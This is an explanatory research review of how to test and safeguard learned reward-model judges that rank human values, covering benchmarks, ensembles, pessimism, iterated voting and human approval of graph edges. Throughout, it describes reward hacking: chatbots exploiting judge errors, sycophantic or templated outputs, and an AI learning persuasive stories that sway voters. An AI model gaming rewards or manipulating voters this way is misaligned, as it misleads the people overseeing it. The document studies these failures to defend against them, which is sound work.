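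For some subjects, the choice of base model can matter more than anything else. On mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and they saw no clear pattern in the effect of the training data. Nobody has measured whether the base model matters as much for judging values.

### Searching for failures automatically

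A developer can also use a judge's scores to look for its mistakes. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) took a model that writes good answers and steered it, word by word, towards answers that the reward model scored low. They also steered a model trained to write bad answers towards high scores. Compared with random edits and prompts based on known weaknesses, their method found more underrated good answers and about as many overrated bad ones.

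Pathmanathan and Huang corrected the failures and added them to the training data, which grew by about 10%. The retrained reward model handled padding, repetition and misspellings better on average, but capital letters slightly worse. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. They point out that the method finds examples of failure without explaining them, and that no search of this kind can cover every failure.

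The method also depends on knowing which answers are good. For harmful requests, GPT-4 and Gemini could check that. For wisdom, a model asked to write hollow values cards might produce a sound one by accident, and a language model checking the cards might make the same mistakes as the judge, so people would have to read the cards the search found.

### Do benchmark scores predict results after optimization?

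The right test depends on how the developer uses the judge. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of their picks. But picking the best of 16 is light optimization. It produces 1.8 nats of KL divergence, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000.

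Scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a chatbot. Low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they had a different starting model from the chatbot or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

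A benchmark for values could help a developer reject bad judges, but passing it wouldn't prove that a judge is good. The developer would still need people to examine the optimized model's output.

### Where to spend new votes

Random pairs are a poor use of those people's time. Suppose the judge overrates a pious phrase that appears in one draft in 1,000. There is only about a one-in-three chance that the phrase appears anywhere in 194 random pairs of drafts. If the judge instead picks the best of 1,000 drafts 194 times, about 123 of the winners would contain it.

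A better plan is to sample the cards that the optimized model favors. The developer draws 1,000 draft cards for a context, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and asks a person to compare it with a random draft, without saying which is which. Repeating this with 10 and 100 drafts shows how the result changes with more optimization. If the judge's scores keep rising while people prefer its picks less often, the judge is being overoptimized. People should also vote on some pairs where the two base models disagree, and on a few random pairs to measure ordinary accuracy.

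The number of votes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose people agree with the judge 60% of the time, and the developer wants an 80% chance of telling this apart from coin-flipping at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

n = [(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.10]² ≈ 194

At 70% agreement, 47 votes would be enough. At 55%, it would take 783.

These votes must be independent. If fifteen people vote on the same pair, a misleading card will mislead many of them, so their votes provide much less information than fifteen votes on different pairs. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the developer needs about 740 votes at 15 per pair to match 194 independent ones. The simplest solution is to recruit 194 people and give each a different pair.

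### Ratings from experts on questions with no agreed answer

More votes make the result more precise, but they can't correct a mistake that most voters share. Experts who spend longer on each case might catch some of these mistakes, although they often disagree on questions of value too. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026), experts rated arguments instead of conclusions. The dataset has 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other fields. The experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, and how clear it is. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

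One position is that an "ought" can be derived from facts alone. Its argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique at or near 0, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique, that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, got 0.95 or more from all three experts.

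Having experts rate arguments reduced their disagreement but didn't remove it. In one trial, the experts rated 52 critiques separately and then discussed them for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. They also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion. On 209 critiques rated by two experts, the second expert's average error against the first was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. GPT-5 was the best model tested, but much stronger models have appeared since. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of the dataset to score models as raters.

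Someone could build a similar test for values from the reasons behind each edge. For the homework pair, experts would rate the claim that curiosity drives achievement more powerfully than discipline. A developmental psychologist could say how well it holds for a ten-year-old. The judge would rate the same reasons. Cooper and colleagues warn that style can reveal a critique's strength in their dataset, because most of the model-written critiques are weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are nearly always strong. In a dataset about values, the same people should write both the good and the bad reasons.

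## Which safeguards limit the harm from the judge's errors?

Testing will reveal only some of a judge's errors, so a developer also needs ways to limit the harm from the rest. Safeguards can restrain the optimization, improve the judge, or leave it less to decide. Researchers have tried many of these on ordinary reward models, but apparently none on a judge of wisdom.

### Stopping before the errors take over

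The simplest safeguard is to optimize less. A developer can choose among fewer drafts, stop training early, or penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The safe amount of optimization depends on how many comparisons the judge learned from. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL divergence of best-of-N also grows with the logarithm of N, so with ten times as many comparisons, a developer can choose among about ten times as many drafts.

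Suppose again that the judge overrates a phrase found in one draft in 1,000. With 100 comparisons, each relevant to a tenth of contexts, the rule limits selection to best-of-56. The phrase then appears in about 5% of the winning cards, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The limit makes this failure rarer but doesn't correct the judge's error.

A model can also pick up a bad habit without changing much. Wang and colleagues point out that KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, so adopting a sycophantic tone may use very little of the KL budget.

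A limit can also be too strict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small models to write stories, using judges trained to imitate a larger "gold" judge. They rated the story-writing models on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into a score, as in chess. Making the penalty for moving away from the original model 50 times weaker raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Even the loosest setting was not clearly too loose, so a developer who cautiously chose the strictest would have missed most of the improvement.

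Some researchers look for warning signs inside the model. Wang and colleagues describe a sharp drop in the total size of the final layer's activations, which can mean that the model has begun to produce a high-scoring template regardless of the user's question. For wisdom, the most direct signal is still people's votes on the winning cards at each level of optimization.

### Combining several judges

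An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained judges whose scores the developer combines. If one judge overrates a card by accident, the others may not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much such judges differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They trained five reward models on each copy for each task. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time on both summaries and chat. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate each other's choices.

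Ensembles of five judges worked better when the judges had different pretraining than when only their later training differed, and both kinds beat a single judge. Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining scores by the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and found the minimum worse than the others. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so one judge might score every card in a context 10 points higher than another does. Most of these methods therefore require a developer to put the scores on a common scale first. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

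How much an average helps depends on how far the judges' errors are correlated. If every judge's errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, averaging k judges leaves this fraction of the error variance:

r + (1 − r)/k

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges leaves 60% of the error variance, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%. In the earlier example, where gold scores and errors had equal variance, averaging five such judges would raise the average gold score of the best of 100 cards from about 1.8 to 2.0. With a perfect judge, it would be 2.5.

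*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more general result. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel, but the optimized model converges on the members' average preference, including any bias they share. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this effect in practice. In one case, every judge gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Models trained on ensembles for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

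Wang and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of judges substantially reduced overoptimization, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. But in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that averaging judges from successive rounds of training worked no better than using the latest judge alone.

For values, an ensemble of Llama-based and Gemma-based judges should at least reduce the effect of the two model families' different leanings towards agency and communion. But all the judges would learn from the same votes on the same GPT-4 stories. If voters reward text that sounds reflective, the judges can all learn to do the same and could all prefer "Honoring the Unfolding".

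### Scoring unfamiliar values low

*Pessimism* means subtracting a penalty from a score when the judge has little evidence for it:

cautious score = score − k × uncertainty

The developer chooses k. The uncertainty can be the disagreement within an ensemble, or it can come from the rated pairs themselves. For the simple scoring formula, w · φ, a standard estimate is

uncertainty = √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)

where x is the difference between the embeddings of a new card and a familiar one. The matrix A summarizes how the two cards in each rated pair differ. The estimate is large when the new card differs from the familiar one in a way that no rated pair did.

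Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) that a model trained on an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge can fail where one trained on a pessimistic judge succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant options well enough. They also list a method from Huang and colleagues (2025) among those that can reduce the harm from overoptimization.

The coverage requirement is a serious problem here, because the comparisons don't cover new values. Suppose the best familiar card scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a new card scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5. With k = 1, their cautious scores are 1.8 and 1.5, so the familiar card wins even though the new card's original score is higher. If k is large, a card that people have already rated nearly always wins, and the developer has little reason left to train the judge.

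New votes can correct this. If votes on the new card left its score at 3.0 but cut the uncertainty to 0.5, its cautious score would be 2.5, and it would win. So a developer could have the chatbot act on the cautious score, but ask people to vote on the cards with the highest score *plus* uncertainty, which are most likely to be better than anything in the graph.

Pessimism helps only where the judge is uncertain about the things it gets wrong. "Honoring the Unfolding" mentions both discipline and curiosity, so its embedding may be close to those of familiar cards, which would make its penalty small. A wise value expressed in unusual language could get a much larger penalty, and pessimism would then favour the wrong card.

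### Collecting new votes as the model changes

Another safeguard is to have people vote on the cards that optimization produces, retrain the judge on those votes, and optimize again.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this with chatbot answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the voters, the judge had 70 million parameters, and the chatbot had 410 million. In each round, the current chatbot answered 1,000 instructions twice, the simulated voters picked the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new judge and optimized the chatbot against it.

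In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive if the chatbot had restarted from its original version each time. Judges trained on the pooled votes from all rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Restarting mattered a great deal. When the researchers continued from the previous round's chatbot instead of restarting, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. A developer who finds that a chatbot has learned to exploit the judge's errors should therefore fix the judge and also return to an earlier version of the chatbot. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

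A round of this size would take 333 people casting three votes each, and the moral graph's 1,500 votes would be enough for one and a half rounds. The new votes should also record when two values are merely different and how sure each voter is, because Sun and colleagues found that choices alone don't show how strong a preference is.

In the experiment, the simulated voters were right by definition, so more of their votes could only bring the judge closer to the gold standard. Real voters make mistakes, and training on quick human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. If people vote for a hollow card, the next judge will learn to score it highly, and the next round will produce more cards like it.

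Replacing the voters with a language model would be cheaper, but Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a model that keep adapting to each other without outside information can converge on shared shortcuts. They conclude that human preference data remain necessary.

### Sending uncertain pairs to people

A developer can also let the judge abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, and have people decide those pairs.

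To set the threshold, the developer needs rated pairs that the judge hasn't trained on. If the judge makes no mistakes on 30 such pairs above the threshold, its true error rate there could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Even no mistakes on 100 pairs, which is the number of edges in the graph, would only show that the error rate is probably below 3%.

Confidence can be measured by the judge's own probability or by whether its verdict stays the same when the order of the options is swapped. For the small models in Shaik and colleagues' swap test, the verdicts that changed with the order were essentially guesses. Abstaining on them would have removed those guesses, but about a third of the remaining verdicts would still have been wrong.

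Disagreement between judges with different pretraining is a third measure. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this disagreement increased during reinforcement learning, so it gives more warning as the risk grows, but people would also have to decide more pairs.

A threshold set using ordinary pairs may fail after heavy optimization, because a large search favours cards that the judge overrates, possibly with high confidence. The developer should therefore set the threshold using cards that win the search, and reset it whenever the amount of optimization changes.

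Abstaining can also be expensive. If the judge abstained on a fifth of the 21,420 combinations of pair and context, and each abstention needed 15 human votes, the developer would have to recruit 21,420 people to cast three votes each. Asking people only about pairs that could change which value ranks first would be much cheaper.

Sometimes people will find neither value wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues would let the model use its own discretion for conflicts left out of the graph. In the homework case, a chatbot could describe both curiosity and a healthy family environment to the parent, who knows the boy.

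### Do judges that give reasons hold up better?

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which often makes them more accurate and lets people read and object to their reasons. But in their April 2026 review of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the more accurate judges were often worse sources of reward.

In their story-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it, in two versions, one that reasoned before giving a verdict and one that gave only a verdict.

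At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight settings. At their peak, the models trained with verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, or about a 67% win rate. By the end of training, they had dropped an average of 60 points from their peak, compared with 130 for the models trained with reasoning judges.

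The same pattern appeared within a single reasoning judge. Further training raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced the better writer.

This doesn't show that reasoning harms a judge. The two versions also differed in their training, and the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is no clear difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best writer opened with the same line. The gold judge still rated that writer highly, so its ratings are a questionable guide to good writing.

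It is safer to conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show how well a judge will work in training, which matches Malik and colleagues' benchmark results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also found that four judges with about equal accuracy beforehand performed differently once training began, and the more capable ones tended to hold up better. Size also helped in the story experiment, where a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge gave the best results when used to train a 4-billion-parameter writer. A developer choosing between wiser-than judges should run a short trial optimization with each and have people compare the results.

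Written reasons are still useful for checking, since experts can rate them like the reasons behind an edge. But Wang and colleagues describe evidence that models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers, and training that rewards only the verdict doesn't correct this. Some newer methods also train judges on whether their reasons are sound. A developer could also ask the judge to argue for the opposite verdict. If both arguments seem equally good, the reasons provide little support for either verdict.

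### Looking values up instead of judging them

Even with all these safeguards, the judge decides most of the unrated comparisons. The alternative is Klingefjord and colleagues' first training method, which looks up the graph's top-ranked card for the context and scores answers only on how well they follow that card.

A newly written card can't win this way, however profound it sounds, because only cards with votes have a rank. The developer can also trace bad advice from the chatbot to a card and the votes behind it.

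The software might still match a boy who is being bullied to "When motivation is an issue" and retrieve a card about sparking his interest in schoolwork. A model trained to follow that card could learn to mention curiosity constantly, because the adherence score is also a proxy. A card's rank may also depend on a few noisy votes.

The main drawback is limited coverage. The graph has 85 values and very few contexts, so a question about caring for a dying parent might have no good match. The developer would need to set a minimum level of similarity, below which the chatbot falls back on its ordinary behaviour.

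A compromise between the two methods would let a judge rank cards in contexts that nobody voted on, but only cards that people had accepted as their own. An optimizer could then search at most 85 cards instead of every text a model might write. The table compares how much each method covers.

| Method | New contexts | New values | Who ranks the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted judge | Covered | Covered | The judge |
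| Judge restricted to people's cards | Covered | Not covered | The judge |
| Looking up the top card | Covered if a similar context exists | Not covered | Voters |
| AI-proposed edges | Covered after a vote | Covered after a vote | Voters |

### Letting people approve each new edge

The last method in the table lets AI systems propose cards and edges, which enter the graph only after people endorse them. A wiser-than judge could choose which proposals people see. If it overrates a card, the usual result is some wasted votes rather than bad advice to thousands of parents. If it underrates a wise card, though, nobody will notice the mistake, so the developer should set aside some votes for proposals picked at random.

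This method can reach values that no participant has articulated, but only as fast as people can vote. At 15 votes per edge and three votes per person, each edge takes five people, so 10,000 edges would take 50,000 people. Using weaker AI systems to check some of the proposals would be faster, but a learned judge would again be making those decisions.

People can also wrongly endorse a change, because they vote after reading a story that favours it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that voters may not have applied the study's definition of "wiser".

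Suppose 30% of people would endorse a certain bad edge after reading a plain description of it. With 15 independent voters, the edge would win a majority about 5% of the time. If a persuasive story raised the share to 60%, the edge would win 79% of the time. An AI system that learned from past votes which stories succeed could produce such stories routinely, so the vote would become another proxy score to optimize.

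Under a stricter rule that required 12 of the 15 votes, the bad edge with the persuasive story would pass only 9% of the time. But a good edge that 80% of people endorse would fail about 35% of the time.

A single mistake can matter a lot because PageRank passes most of a card's weight to the cards that voters found wiser. If voters endorsed an edge from "Igniting Curiosity" to the hollow card "Honoring the Unfolding", the hollow card could become the top value for homework questions, even though nobody had compared it with anything else.

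For edges that would change the top card, the developer should ask for more than a vote on one story. Voters could read arguments for each direction, written by different models, and the edge could stay provisional until some parents had tried the new value for a few months. This process would be far too slow to use on every edge, but with so few contexts, only a small number of edges decide which card comes first.
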